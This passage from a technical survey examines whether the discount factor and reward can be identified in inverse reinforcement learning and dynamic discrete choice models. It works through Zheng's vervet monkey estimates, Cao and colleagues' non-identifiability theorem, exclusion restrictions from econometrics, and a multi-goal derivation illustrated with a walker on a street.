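Giwa and Lee acknowledge that estimating γ makes the problem more ambiguous, because different combinations of reward and discount factor can give the same likelihood. They propose looking for a sparse reward, which is zero in most states, and argue that the estimates should then converge to the true values. But several policies can be optimal under a sparse reward, and the demonstrator's reward may not be sparse. Giwa and Lee leave to future work how far the data determine the reward and γ, especially when the reward is not sparse.

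### Corrections to the trajectory method

Zheng's master's thesis, *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), corrects several errors in this method. The most important error is in how the method computes the model's expected features. Because a feature's weight depends on when it occurs, the algorithm must track the probability of being in each state at each step. The original algorithm used only each state's total over the whole episode. Zheng computes the probabilities step by step from the initial state distribution, using the policy and transition probabilities.

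Giwa and Lee had also argued that the log-likelihood is concave when rewards are non-negative, so gradient ascent must reach the best pair. Zheng proves that it is concave in the feature weights when γ is fixed, but finds no proof that it is concave in the weights and γ jointly. In later tests on animal data, the log-likelihood is convex in γ over part of its range and concave over the rest. Gradient ascent can therefore stop at a pair that is only locally best.

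γ is also hard to interpret in the trajectory likelihood. Zheng shows that exp(U)/Z generally differs from the product of the action probabilities for a policy that does not change over time, although researchers often treat the two as equal. In one example with γ = 0.1, an agent makes two moves and gets a reward of 1 if it exits. If it has not exited on the first move, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 exits on the second with probability 0.73. Under the trajectory likelihood, this probability is only 0.525, because the reward is discounted to 0.1 by then but the randomness of the choice is not reduced.

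When the outcome of every move is certain, the trajectory model is equivalent to a soft-optimal demonstrator whose temperature at step t is 1/γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the temperature is about 2.9 times as high after ten steps. A demonstrator who grows careless towards the end of a task could therefore look impatient. The joint likelihood above avoids this problem because it keeps λ constant, but that assumption would be wrong if the demonstrator did grow careless.

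### Discount factors estimated from monkeys

Zheng applied the corrected method to wild vervet monkeys, using field data that Arseneau-Robar and colleagues had collected. Five feeding platforms stood in a pentagon, with neighbours five metres apart. Four platforms held three corn kernels each, and the fifth held half a banana in a container. Zheng modelled the reward for each move as

r = w₁ × food − w₂ × distance

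The food value was 1 for the banana and 0.05 for corn, because monkeys in a separate test had preferred the banana by a factor of 20. The unknowns were w₁, w₂ and γ.

In 753 trials, one monkey foraged alone. Using gradient ascent, Zheng estimated a γ of 0.986 from the pooled trials, and between 0.98 and 0.99 when fitting each type of starting platform separately. Zheng concludes that monkeys without competitors are farsighted. The most probable route under the model went round the pentagon in order, which agrees with the field observations.

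In other trials, a second monkey competed for the food. Only 126 of the 299 competitive trials were usable. Zheng modelled one monkey at a time and treated its competitor as part of the environment. Predictions of the competitor's moves came either from how often monkeys had made each move or from a model of strategic reasoning, in which each monkey assumes that the other reasons one level less deeply. The estimates of γ depended on this choice:

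| Prediction of the competitor's moves | Dominant monkey | Subordinate monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 0.817 | 0.575 |
| One level of reasoning | 0.855 | 0.576 |
| Two levels of reasoning | 0.990 | 0.654 |

The subordinate monkey has a lower γ than the dominant one in every row, which fits the idea that it expects to lose food it leaves for later. In the models that best predicted held-out trials, γ was 0.855 for the dominant monkey and 0.654 for the subordinate.

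There are several reasons not to take these numbers as measurements of patience. When Zheng plotted the fit of the first two subordinate models against γ, keeping the learned weights fixed, the best value was 0.01 rather than the reported 0.575 or 0.576, so the search had evidently missed the best γ even for those weights. The food weight w₁ also stayed within its starting range of 10 to 11 in every run, so the results give little idea of what γ would be if food mattered much more or much less.

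The models also omit or misdescribe some of the monkeys' options. The solo model implies that collecting corn has a negative reward, because the penalty for walking exceeds the value of the food. Zheng suggests this may be because the model does not include leaving the site as an option. In the competitive data, a monkey that spends a long time getting the banana out of its container looks as if it has repeatedly chosen to stay where it is. Errors like these can affect the estimated γ, and its true value is unknown, so the estimate can't be checked against it.

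Zheng acknowledges that the problem is ill-posed, since a zero reward with any γ is a valid solution, and relies on the maximum-entropy model to resolve this. As with the walker, that model rules out a zero reward but not other pairs of reward and γ that explain the same moves equally well.

### The economists' nested method

The numbered procedure above has the same structure as Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. To estimate γ, an economist adds it to the reward parameters that the algorithm searches over. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues show that this algorithm and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning belong to the same class of optimisation problems.

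Much of the computation goes into solving the soft Bellman equation for each trial pair of reward and discount factor. Repeatedly applying the Bellman update becomes very slow as γ approaches 1, so economists usually use Newton's method, which needs only a few iterations. Rawat and Rust explain that the number of operations per iteration grows with the cube of the number of states. A goal-conditioned version would need a separate solution for each goal.

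Hotz and Miller introduced a method in 1993 that needs less computation. The analyst first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the analyst then solves K + 1 sets of linear equations and uses the solutions to fit the weights by ordinary logistic regression. The equations contain γ, so the analyst must solve them again for each trial value of γ, but doesn't have to solve the soft Bellman equation for every trial reward. However, errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into the reward. With many goals and few demonstrations of each, these errors could be large.

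In economics, *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018) shows that γ can be generically identifiable along with the payoff parameters, that is, identifiable except in special cases.

### Plotting the fit against γ

An optimiser always returns some value of γ, even if other values fit equally well. The profile likelihood can reveal this. The analyst fixes γ at each point on a grid, such as 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.99, refits the reward each time, and plots the best log-likelihood obtained:

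ℓ(γ) = the largest L(θ,γ) over all θ

The highest point on the curve is the joint estimate. If the curve is flat, the data do not constrain γ under the assumed form of reward. If γ is identifiable and the sample is large, the values of γ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

Refitting the reward at every γ is essential. The table shows the results when the walker turns right on 87 of 100 lunches, λ is 1, and the value of the kiosk is fixed at 6.

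| γ | Log-likelihood with the café fixed at 10 | Refitted value of the café | Log-likelihood after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −117.7 | 46 | −38.6 |
| 0.5 | −103.9 | 22 | −38.6 |
| 0.7 | −62.1 | 14 | −38.6 |
| 0.9 | −38.6 | 10 | −38.6 |

After refitting, every γ in the table fits the data equally well, although the data seem to place γ between roughly 0.85 and 0.96 when the café is fixed at 10. Zheng's plots for the monkeys also hold the weights fixed, as in the second column, so even a clear peak in them does not show that the data determine γ. The plots can still show that a reported γ is not the best one, as they do for the two subordinate models.

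A profile takes longer to compute than a single estimate because the analyst must fit the reward once for each γ, but the fits can run in parallel. Each fit can start from several initial rewards to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor solution. The analyst can also use the same fits to predict held-out demonstrations and choose γ by cross-validation.

With goal-labelled demonstrations, the analyst can draw a separate curve for each goal. If each goal has its own reward parameters, the profile for a shared γ is the sum of these curves, so if they are all flat, the profile is flat too. If the goals share reward parameters, a reward that fits one goal at a given γ may not fit another, so the combined curve can have a peak. If the separate curves have clear peaks at different values of γ, either the demonstrator's patience varies with the goal or the assumed form of the reward is wrong for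 at least one goal.

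## Why one demonstrator's behaviour does not determine the pair

The profile likelihood for the walker's 100 lunches was flat because every γ fitted the lunches equally well when paired with a suitable value of the café. A theorem by Cao and colleagues implies that the same ambiguity arises with every soft-optimal demonstrator, unless the analyst restricts the reward. The theorem assumes the analyst knows the policy and the transition probabilities exactly, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity.

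### A reward for every discount factor

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summing over next states s′

To check this, suppose the next states have the values v. Adding their discounted expected value to the reward cancels the last term, so Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since v(s) is the same for every action in a state, it drops out of the softmax formula and leaves π. The value of the state is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. Therefore v solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

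The formula also covers every reward that could have produced the policy. Whatever the demonstrator's true reward and γ are, they determine a value function, and setting v to that function gives the true reward.

Cao and colleagues state the theorem for a fixed γ, but the policy does not limit which γ the analyst may fix. To convert a reward that fits at one discount factor, γ₁, into one that fits at another, γ₂, the analyst keeps v the same and adds (γ₁ − γ₂) times the expected value of the next state to the reward. If γ₂ is lower, the demonstrator gives the future less weight, and the added term makes up the difference in the immediate reward.

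With v = 0, the formula reduces to r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). The discount factor multiplies zero, so this reward fits the behaviour at every γ. It describes a demonstrator who chooses each action for its immediate reward and expects no value from the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a myopic demonstrator. These methods make a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Treating each action's probability as proportional to exp(r(s,a)) then amounts to assuming a constant value function.

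The log-policy reward contains no more information than the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that learning a reward of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is ordinary imitation.

It is still useful for comparing policies. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that it gives the correct difference in expected discounted reward between any two policies in the same environment, whatever the true reward is. But the analyst needs the demonstrator's γ to calculate that difference. Suppose a person with λ = 1 comes to a fork where both paths lead to the same second fork, and takes the better path at each fork with probability 0.8. Seen from the start, always taking the better path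 at the second fork is worth 1.386γ more than always taking the worse one. The difference is 1.25 if γ is 0.9 but 0.69 if γ is 0.5.

### Potential shaping and the number of free values

The two terms in v are potential shaping. They leave behaviour unchanged because their discounted sum along any path collapses:

[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + … = v(s₀)

The shaping terms add the same amount to the return of every course of action from s₀, so no choice changes. The terms cancel only if the demonstrator discounts by the same γ that appears in them. For example, shaping terms built with γ = 0.9 would alter the choices of a demonstrator with γ = 0.5.

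Potential shaping is only part of the ambiguity for a perfectly optimal demonstrator, since a constant reward, for example, also explains any behaviour. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Kang states that two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, provided the transition probabilities and γ are fixed. Kang traces this result to an economics paper, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, in which Magnac and Thesmar (2002) derived the exact degree of under-identification of dynamic discrete choice models. If γ is unknown, each possible γ has its own family of rewards that produce the demonstrator's policy and differ only by potential shaping, and the log-policy reward belongs to every family.

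Cao and colleagues also explain the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves n free numbers, the values v(s). If γ is also unknown, there are n + 1 free numbers.

The theorem applies to each goal separately, with v(s,g) in place of v(s), so G goals leave nG free numbers plus one for a shared γ. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 goals, the reward has 1,000 entries and the policy supplies 800 numbers, leaving 200 free numbers plus γ. The reward λ log π(a|s,g) fits the behaviour for all 20 goals at every γ.

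Restricting the reward to a simple formula leaves fewer free parameters but may not eliminate them all. Cao and colleagues analyse a control problem where the state and action are single real numbers and the reward is a quadratic function of both, with six coefficients. The policy is a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the state, so it is described by three numbers: the slope and intercept of the mean, and the variance. Three coefficients therefore remain free even when γ is known, though one of them only adds a constant to the reward.

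A good fit is also no evidence that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. The formula would supply a reward, at any γ, even for the policy of someone who picked actions by habit or from a table of random numbers. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) likewise notes that data on choices and states cannot falsify the economists' version of the model unless the analyst adds an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes future rewards but not the current one.

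### Three explanations of one choice

For example, a person at a fork takes the path to A with probability 0.8 and the path to B with probability 0.2, then stays permanently at whichever one they reach. The reward at B is zero, and λ is 1.

By the softmax formula, the two Q values differ by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Any pair that produces this gap fits exactly, including these three:

- With γ = 0, the person receives 1.386 for taking the path to A and nothing afterwards.
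- With γ = 0.5, the person receives 1.386 for every step spent in A. This is worth 2.77 on arrival and 1.386 at the fork, one step earlier.
- With γ = 0.9, the person receives 0.154 for every step spent in A. This is worth 1.54 on arrival and again 1.386 at the fork.

In general, a reward of 1.386(1 − γ)/γ per step in A fits the demonstrator's behaviour at any γ between 0 and 1. The first pair describes someone who enjoys the path itself and doesn't care where it leads, while the third describes someone who cares only about being at A and is patient enough to value a long stay.

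We could not tell them apart from any number of visits to this fork, but we might if the path changed. Suppose roadworks delay arrival at A and leave everything else the same. Each extra step multiplies the value of being in A by γ but does not affect a reward for taking the path. The table gives the predicted probability of choosing A.

| Pair | No delay | One extra step | Five extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
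| γ = 0, 1.386 for taking the path | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| γ = 0.5, 1.386 per step in A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| γ = 0.9, 0.154 per step in A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Watching the person after the delay would rule out some of these pairs, but the analyst could infer γ only by also assuming something about where the reward comes from. At γ = 0.5, the person might instead receive 0.616 for taking the path and 0.770 per step in A. These rewards also fit the original choices, and they predict that the person would choose A with probability 0.73 after a delay of one step. The log-policy reward predicts 0.80 after any delay, at any γ. If the person kept choosing A just as often, they might be myopic, or they might be patient and like the path itself.

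### Reward scale and temperature

Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks just like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Analysts therefore cannot separate the size of the reward from the temperature λ by observing behaviour, so they usually set λ to 1.

Fixing λ by convention does much less harm than fixing γ. Doubling both λ and every reward leaves the predictions unchanged in any environment, including one with a new delay or a road closure. Changing γ and adjusting the reward to compensate preserves the predictions only in the original environment. The choice of λ matters only if the analyst compares the sizes of two people's rewards, or if λ changes between situations.

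Fixing the size of the reward does not determine γ either, because λ then has to be estimated. Suppose reaching A gives a single reward of 1 and ends the task. The gap at the fork divided by λ is now γ/λ, which must equal 1.386. Both γ = 0.9 with λ = 0.65 and γ = 0.5 with λ = 0.36 satisfy this. After a delay of one step, these pairs again predict probabilities of 0.78 and 0.67, respectively.

### Shortest paths and single prizes

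Researchers who work with goals usually restrict the reward far more than the theorem does. But if moves are deterministic, the shortest path is optimal at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, whether the agent receives a single reward at the goal or a constant penalty per step. Optimal demonstrations would therefore not reveal γ, even from a hundred starting points.

The decision to set out at all depends on both γ and the size of the prize. Suppose that a walker who could stay at home at no cost instead walks ten steps to a prize, at a cost of c per step. The prize must be worth at least 19c if γ is 0.9, and at least 2,046c if γ is 0.5. An analyst who does not know the value of the prize therefore cannot tell from the walk which of these values of γ is correct.

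Choices between different prizes at different distances also leave the pair ambiguous, even though they force the demonstrator to trade reward against delay. A prize B that arrives after n steps is worth Bγⁿ. Raising this to any positive power k gives Bᵏ(γᵏ)ⁿ, which is the value of a prize Bᵏ after the same delay to a demonstrator with discount factor γᵏ. Raising positive numbers to a positive power never changes their order, so the two demonstrators rank all such options identically.

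For example, suppose one path leads to a prize of 1 in 2 steps and another to a prize of 10 in 5 steps. With γ = 0.4, the paths are worth 0.16 and 0.10, so the path to the smaller prize is better. Replacing the prizes and γ with their square roots gives prizes of 1 and 3.16 and a γ of 0.63. The paths are then worth 0.40 and 0.32, so the path to the smaller prize is still better. Varying the delays cannot distinguish the two explanations, because under both of them the larger prize is worth waiting at most about 2.5 extra steps for.

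A gamble can distinguish the two candidate pairs. The demonstrator chooses between the small prize for certain and a 20 per cent chance of the large one, both after the same delay. Because the delay affects both options equally, γ cancels out. If the large prize is worth 10, the gamble is worth twice as much as the small prize, so the demonstrator should take it. If the large prize is worth 3.16, the gamble is worth only 0.63 times as much, so the demonstrator should refuse it.

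The gamble works because it measures the prizes without involving time, but it also relies on the demonstrator maximising expected reward. Someone who dislikes risk for its own sake might refuse the gamble even if the large prize were worth 10, and the analyst would then infer too low a value for the large prize and too high a γ.

A soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour is more informative, since the frequency of each choice depends on how far apart the options are in value. In the prize example, the gap is 0.058 under the first explanation and 0.080 under the second. If λ is known, enough observations would distinguish the two explanations. If λ is unknown, the second explanation gives the same choice probabilities at this fork as the first when its temperature is 1.39 times as high.

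### Why an estimator still returns one number

When the data do not determine γ, the value that an estimator returns comes from some other part of the procedure.

When several rewards explain one demonstrator's behaviour equally well, the reward an optimiser finds may depend on its starting point. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the optimiser the correct γ of 0.95 and the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. They then ran it from six random starting points. Every run reproduced the policy with errors in the action probabilities on the order of 0.0001, but none recovered the true reward. When they added the policy of a second agent with the same reward and a different known γ, the runs recovered the reward up to a constant.

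Those runs did not have to estimate γ. If γ must also be estimated, gradient ascent can stop anywhere on a curve of pairs with equal likelihood. At the fork, this curve contains every γ between 0 and 1, each paired with a reward of 1.386(1 − γ)/γ per step in A. Starting the search from several values of γ would expose the problem if the searches ended at different pairs with the same likelihood.

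Analysts often add a penalty on large rewards to stabilise an estimate, but this can hide the ambiguity by making one of the answers look best. At the fork, the reward per step in A falls from 1.386 at γ = 0.5 to 0.154 at γ = 0.9 and 0.014 at γ = 0.99. All three fit equally well, so the penalty pushes the estimate of γ towards 1, however impatient the person is. Every starting point might then lead to the same γ because of the penalty alone, and this agreement could be mistaken for strong evidence.

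Each of the three pairs in the table has exactly one non-zero reward, so the preference for sparse rewards that Giwa and Lee proposed as a remedy does not distinguish between them.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select, from all the rewards that fit the policy, the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits in the long run. They prove that this reward is unique and that their estimate approaches it as the data grow. They describe it as a canonical representative of the rewards that fit, and do not claim that it is the demonstrator's own. Their analysis assumes that γ and λ are known.

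The assumed form of the reward can also determine γ, often by design. Suppose a person can reach a prize by a path of 2 steps or one of 4, and takes the shorter path 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, a prize of 9.0 fits if γ is 0.9, and a prize of 7.4 fits if γ is 0.5. A second fork, where the same prize is 5 or 7 steps away, can distinguish these cases, because the person should take the shorter path there 73 per cent of the time if γ is 0.9 and 54 per cent if γ is 0.5.

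If the prize is the only reward, the log-odds at the second fork are γ³ times those at the first, whatever the size of the prize, so an observed 73 per cent means that γ must be 0.9. But if the longer path at the second fork begins with a steep climb that has a reward of −0.84 for the person, a γ of 0.5 fits both forks as well. If that is the true γ, an analyst who leaves out the climb will still estimate 0.9, and more data will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

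### Recent results take γ as given

Work published in 2025 and 2026 has made the theory more general and the estimates more efficient, mostly without trying to recover the discount factor γ. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known because identifying it from choices requires additional assumptions or sources of information. Given γ, their method produces valid confidence intervals for quantities such as the expected reward of a new policy. These intervals account for errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities, but not for uncertainty about γ.

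*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, with policies that change over time. The function v can take any value at each state and step except at the last step, where it must be zero. Fixing the number of steps therefore does not remove the ambiguity if the reward may also change from step to step. The paper uses sparsity and low rank as further criteria for choosing a reward.

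*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) follows economists in fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Given γ, the policy and the transition probabilities, this uniquely determines the reward of every other action. According to the paper, the anchor action and its reward can be chosen arbitrarily if the aim is only to find some reward compatible with the policy.

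An arbitrary anchor does not affect predictions in the original environment, but it can make them wrong after the environment changes. At the fork, a person in A can only stay, so staying must be the anchor. Setting its reward to zero in both A and B attributes the whole preference to the choice of path. The resulting reward predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.80 after any delay, at every γ. This prediction is wrong if the person cares only about being in A. The anchor has to be an action whose reward the analyst knows, such as engine replacement in Rust's study of bus maintenance, whose cost is the price of a new engine.

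Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect the ambiguity to the amount of data, for rewards that are weighted sums of features in undiscounted tasks of fixed length. They prove that the directions in which the estimator's loss is flat are exactly any changes to the weights that leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same. If there are no such directions, the squared error in the weights, measured by the curvature of the loss, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of demonstrations. Along a flat direction, the data provide no information, however large n is.

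In their setting the flat directions are the same at every value of the weights, so an analyst can find them once and set them aside. An unknown γ makes this harder because it multiplies the value of the next state, which itself depends on the reward. The equally good pairs at the fork therefore lie on a curve, and an analyst who finds the flat direction at one pair still doesn't know it at another.

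Rawat and Rust list identifying rewards among the foundational challenges that economics and machine learning still share. Economists have made most of the progress on identifying γ, though *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that even they rarely estimate it in applied work on dynamic choice. The paper shows that common economic assumptions about payoffs can do much to identify γ.

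## Assumptions that make the discount factor recoverable

An analyst can recover γ from one demonstrator's behaviour by assuming something about the reward. Magnac and Thesmar found that the economists' model leaves γ undetermined, along with the distribution of the taste shocks and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. They also show that neither an absorbing state, which the decision-maker can never leave, nor a known final date is enough to identify γ, though both are popular assumptions.

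An exclusion restriction, such as a delay that leaves the current reward unchanged, helps identify the discount factor γ. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord give the example of a petrol station's loyalty scheme, whose customers bought petrol more often as they came closer to a reward. If a tank of petrol is worth the same to a customer however many points they hold, the increase in purchases must come from the approaching reward, so the size of the increase carries information about γ.

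### One equation for γ

Abbring and Daljord turn each exclusion restriction into an equation. They choose a reference action, here called 0, and set its reward to zero in every state. Its Q value is then just the discounted value of the next state, and the softmax formula gives

V(s) = −λ log π(0|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,0) V(s′), summing over next states s′

The analyst knows the policy and the transition probabilities, so each trial value of γ determines exactly one V. For any action a other than action 0, let G(s) be the amount by which choosing a instead of 0 raises the expected V of the next state. Then λ times the log-odds of a against 0 equals r(s,a) + γG(s).

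Now suppose that a has the same reward in two states, x and y. Subtracting the equation for y from the equation for x removes that reward:

λ log[π(a|x)/π(0|x)] − λ log[π(a|y)/π(0|y)] = γ[G(x) − G(y)]

The left side is the observed change in behaviour between the two states. The right side depends only on γ, which also enters G through V.

Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many values of γ below any fixed limit less than 1 solve this equation. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that there are always fewer solutions than states, but there can still be more than one. In an example from Abbring and Daljord with three states and two actions, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability 0.50 in state x, 0.49 in state y and 0.10 in the third state. The left side is 0.040 when λ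 is 1, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 solve the equation. The demonstrator gives the future little weight at γ = 0.34 and nearly full weight at γ = 0.95, but the difference in G between x and y falls from 0.118 to 0.042.

The solution for γ is unique in some problems. When Harold Zurcher replaces a bus engine, its mileage returns to zero whatever he did the month before. This makes the equation linear in γ, so one pair of mileages with equal running costs would be enough to identify γ. Abbring and Daljord doubt that such a pair exists for Zurcher, since running costs may rise steadily with mileage.

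Magnac and Thesmar's exclusion restriction always gives a linear equation, but it is harder to justify. It requires two states to have the same "current value", which is the difference in value between taking action a now and the reference action next, and taking the reference action both times, with optimal choices afterwards. Despite its name, the current value includes expected rewards from the distant future. Abbring and Daljord argue that few real situations would hold it constant while changing the demonstrator's incentives. In their three-state example, this restriction would give γ = 0.31, which matches neither solution of their own equation.

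### Testing an exclusion restriction

An exclusion restriction also makes the model testable, because the equation may have no solution between 0 and 1. In the three-state example, lowering the probability of action a in state y from 0.49 to 0.48 removes both solutions. The analyst would then know that the restriction, or some other part of the model, was false. But a false restriction can still produce a plausible γ, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the choices alone.

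A second restriction gives a second equation, which the true γ must also solve. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one equation has the solutions 0.17 and 0.90 and the other has 0.07 and 0.90, so γ must be 0.90. In practice, small errors can prevent this. When they added errors to the choice probabilities that were too small to show at two decimal places, the solutions moved to 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no γ solved both. They suggest reporting every γ that comes close enough to solving both equations, which here means 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

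The equations also depend on the model's assumptions about taste shocks and the form of discounting. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that every γ becomes possible again if the taste shocks can have almost any distribution. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers people who give extra weight to the present, and proves that for any fixed discount factors, some set of rewards fits their behaviour.

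### Restricting the form of the reward

Instead of using an exclusion restriction, Komarova and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their method first computes the differences between the actions' values from the observed choice probabilities. For any trial γ, the model's predictions of these differences are linear in the weights, so least squares finds the best weights directly. The remaining misfit depends only on γ, and the analyst can plot it for γ from 0 to 1, much like the profile likelihood.

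If the misfit is zero only at the true γ, the data identify γ. They also identify the weights if no two combinations of features have the same effect on the gaps. Komarova and colleagues show that γ does not depend on how the analyst fixes any weights that the data do not identify. But if there are many weights relative to the number of states, changing the weights can offset any change in γ. A neural network with a goal input could easily be this flexible.

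The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes this work as roughly the complement of Abbring and Daljord's, who leave the form of the payoffs open and obtain a set of possible values of γ. Abbring and Daljord warn that imposing both kinds of assumption at once makes it unclear which determined the estimate. They prefer to estimate γ from the exclusion restriction and then fit the reward.

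Weaker assumptions can narrow γ to a range. In a simulation with a true γ of 0.95, Hao and colleagues assumed only inequalities, such as payoffs rising with certain variables, and narrowed γ to between 0.939 and 0.972. Using crop choices in Story County, Iowa, they assumed that payoffs rise with market profitability and narrowed γ to between 0.681 and 0.848 for farmers who planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time. Most applied studies fix γ higher, between 0.9 and 0.99.

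Hao and colleagues also show that the data can identify γ without identifying the reward. In a simulated market that a firm can enter or leave, they recovered γ = 0.95 even when the firm's entry costs and the value of its assets on exit remained ambiguous.

### When more goals help

Demonstrations of several goals help to identify γ only if the rewards have something in common. One natural assumption is that the goal affects only the reward for arriving. For example, a steep step takes a walker the same effort whatever the destination. Before the walker arrives, the goal then changes future rewards but not the current one, as an exclusion restriction requires.

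Hao and colleagues published the closest result, which covers payoffs in which the effect of one variable does not depend on another. No published work appears to apply the idea to goals, so the derivation and numerical examples below are new.

Let c(s,a) be the shared reward at every state that is not a goal. For each goal, the soft Bellman equation gives

c(s,a) = λ log π(a|s,g) + V(s,g) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′,g), summing over next states s′

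Subtracting the equation for goal 2 from the equation for goal 1 cancels the shared reward:

λ[log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s)] = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) D(s′) − D(s), where D = V₁ − V₂

The analyst observes the left side, which we call ℓ(s,a). Each action in each ordinary state gives one equation. The unknowns are γ and one value of D per state, including the two goals. Three ordinary states with two actions each therefore give six equations in six unknowns.

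### A street with two errands

A street runs from a kiosk, past corners A, B and C, to a letterbox. At each corner, the walker can move one step left, towards the kiosk, or one step right. The errand ends at either end of the street. On lunch days, arriving at the kiosk is worth 6 and arriving at the letterbox is worth nothing. On letter days, the letterbox is worth 5 and the kiosk nothing. Every step has a reward of −1 except the climb from B to C, which has a reward of −2. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the soft Bellman equation gives these probabilities of moving right:

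| Errand | At A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 6.6% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Letter | 77.0% | 85.3% | 96.4% |

An analyst can recover γ from this table without knowing any of the rewards. Moving right from A and moving left from C both lead to B, so subtracting their equations removes the future:

ℓ(A,right) − ℓ(C,left) = D(C) − D(A)

At B, the walker chooses between going to A and going to C. The same difference therefore appears again, but one step later:

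ℓ(B,right) − ℓ(B,left) = γ[D(C) − D(A)]

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

γ = (−3.266 − 1.886)/(−2.458 − 3.267) = 0.90

The temperature λ cancels too. The estimate needs a lot of data because the formula relies on the walker's moves in the wrong direction, which are rare. With 1,000 visits to each corner on each errand, the standard error would be about 0.05. If γ were zero, the walker would behave identically on both errands, and the formula would give zero divided by zero.

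The argument extends well beyond this street. Suppose that another discount factor γ̃, with its own D̃, fitted the same behaviour. Subtracting the two sets of equations gives

Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = D(s) − D̃(s), where w = γD − γ̃D̃

The right side does not depend on the action, so the expected next value of w must be the same for every action. If the actions lead to sufficiently different states, only a constant w can satisfy this, so either γ̃ equals γ or D is the same at every ordinary state. For D to be the same, a change of goal would have to change the value of every ordinary state by the same amount, which would be a coincidence. The data therefore generically identify γ.

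Whether γ can be determined still depends on the layout. On the street, the walker can turn back. If the paths instead only branch and never rejoin, as at the fork, and every move is deterministic, there is always one fewer move than there are states. This gives too few equations to determine γ, however long the paths are.

Even after the analyst has found γ, the shared reward is known only up to potential shaping, because adding the same function v(s) to the values for both goals leaves D unchanged. In the street example, raising the reward for every step out of B by 1 and lowering the reward for every step into B by 0.9 would not change the walker's behaviour on either errand. The equations do determine how the errand changes the value of each end of the street. The kiosk is worth 6 more on lunch days than on letter days, and the letterbox is worth 5 less.

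### When the goal changes the journey

The assumption of a shared reward can easily be false. The next table applies the street formula to walkers whose lunch days are unchanged, always with γ = 0.9, but whose letter days differ in some further way.

| What differs on letter days | Estimated γ |
|---|---|
| Every step has an extra penalty of 1 | 0.90 |
| The cost of every step doubles | 0.76 |
| The climb from B to C costs 1 more | 0.74 |
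| The step from A to B costs 1 more | 1.07 |
| γ is 0.7 | 0.80 |

Urgency doesn't change the estimated discount factor if it adds the same amount to every step's penalty, because that amount cancels in both subtractions. If urgency instead doubles each step's penalty, it adds more to the climb than to level ground, and the estimate falls to 0.76.

Effort that depends on what the walker is carrying causes similar errors. If the letter is really a heavy parcel that makes one stretch of the street harder to walk, the estimated discount factor may be too low or too high, depending on the stretch. An analyst would recognize that an estimate of 1.07 is impossible, but could mistake 0.74 for ordinary impatience.

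With three corners and two errands, no equation is left over to test the assumption. A fourth corner or a third errand would provide one. An analyst could also collect demonstrations in which the walker carries the same parcel on both errands.

A different γ for each goal is harder to deal with. The equation becomes

ℓ(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′) − D(s), where W = γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂

The behaviour restricts only W and D. For any two unequal discount factors, the analyst can solve for values V₁ and V₂ that produce the same W and D at every state. The behaviour for two goals with a shared reward is therefore compatible with every pair of unequal discount factors. Demonstrations on a longer street could rule out a single γ for both errands, but they could not identify the two discount factors.

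### Rewards that depend only on the state

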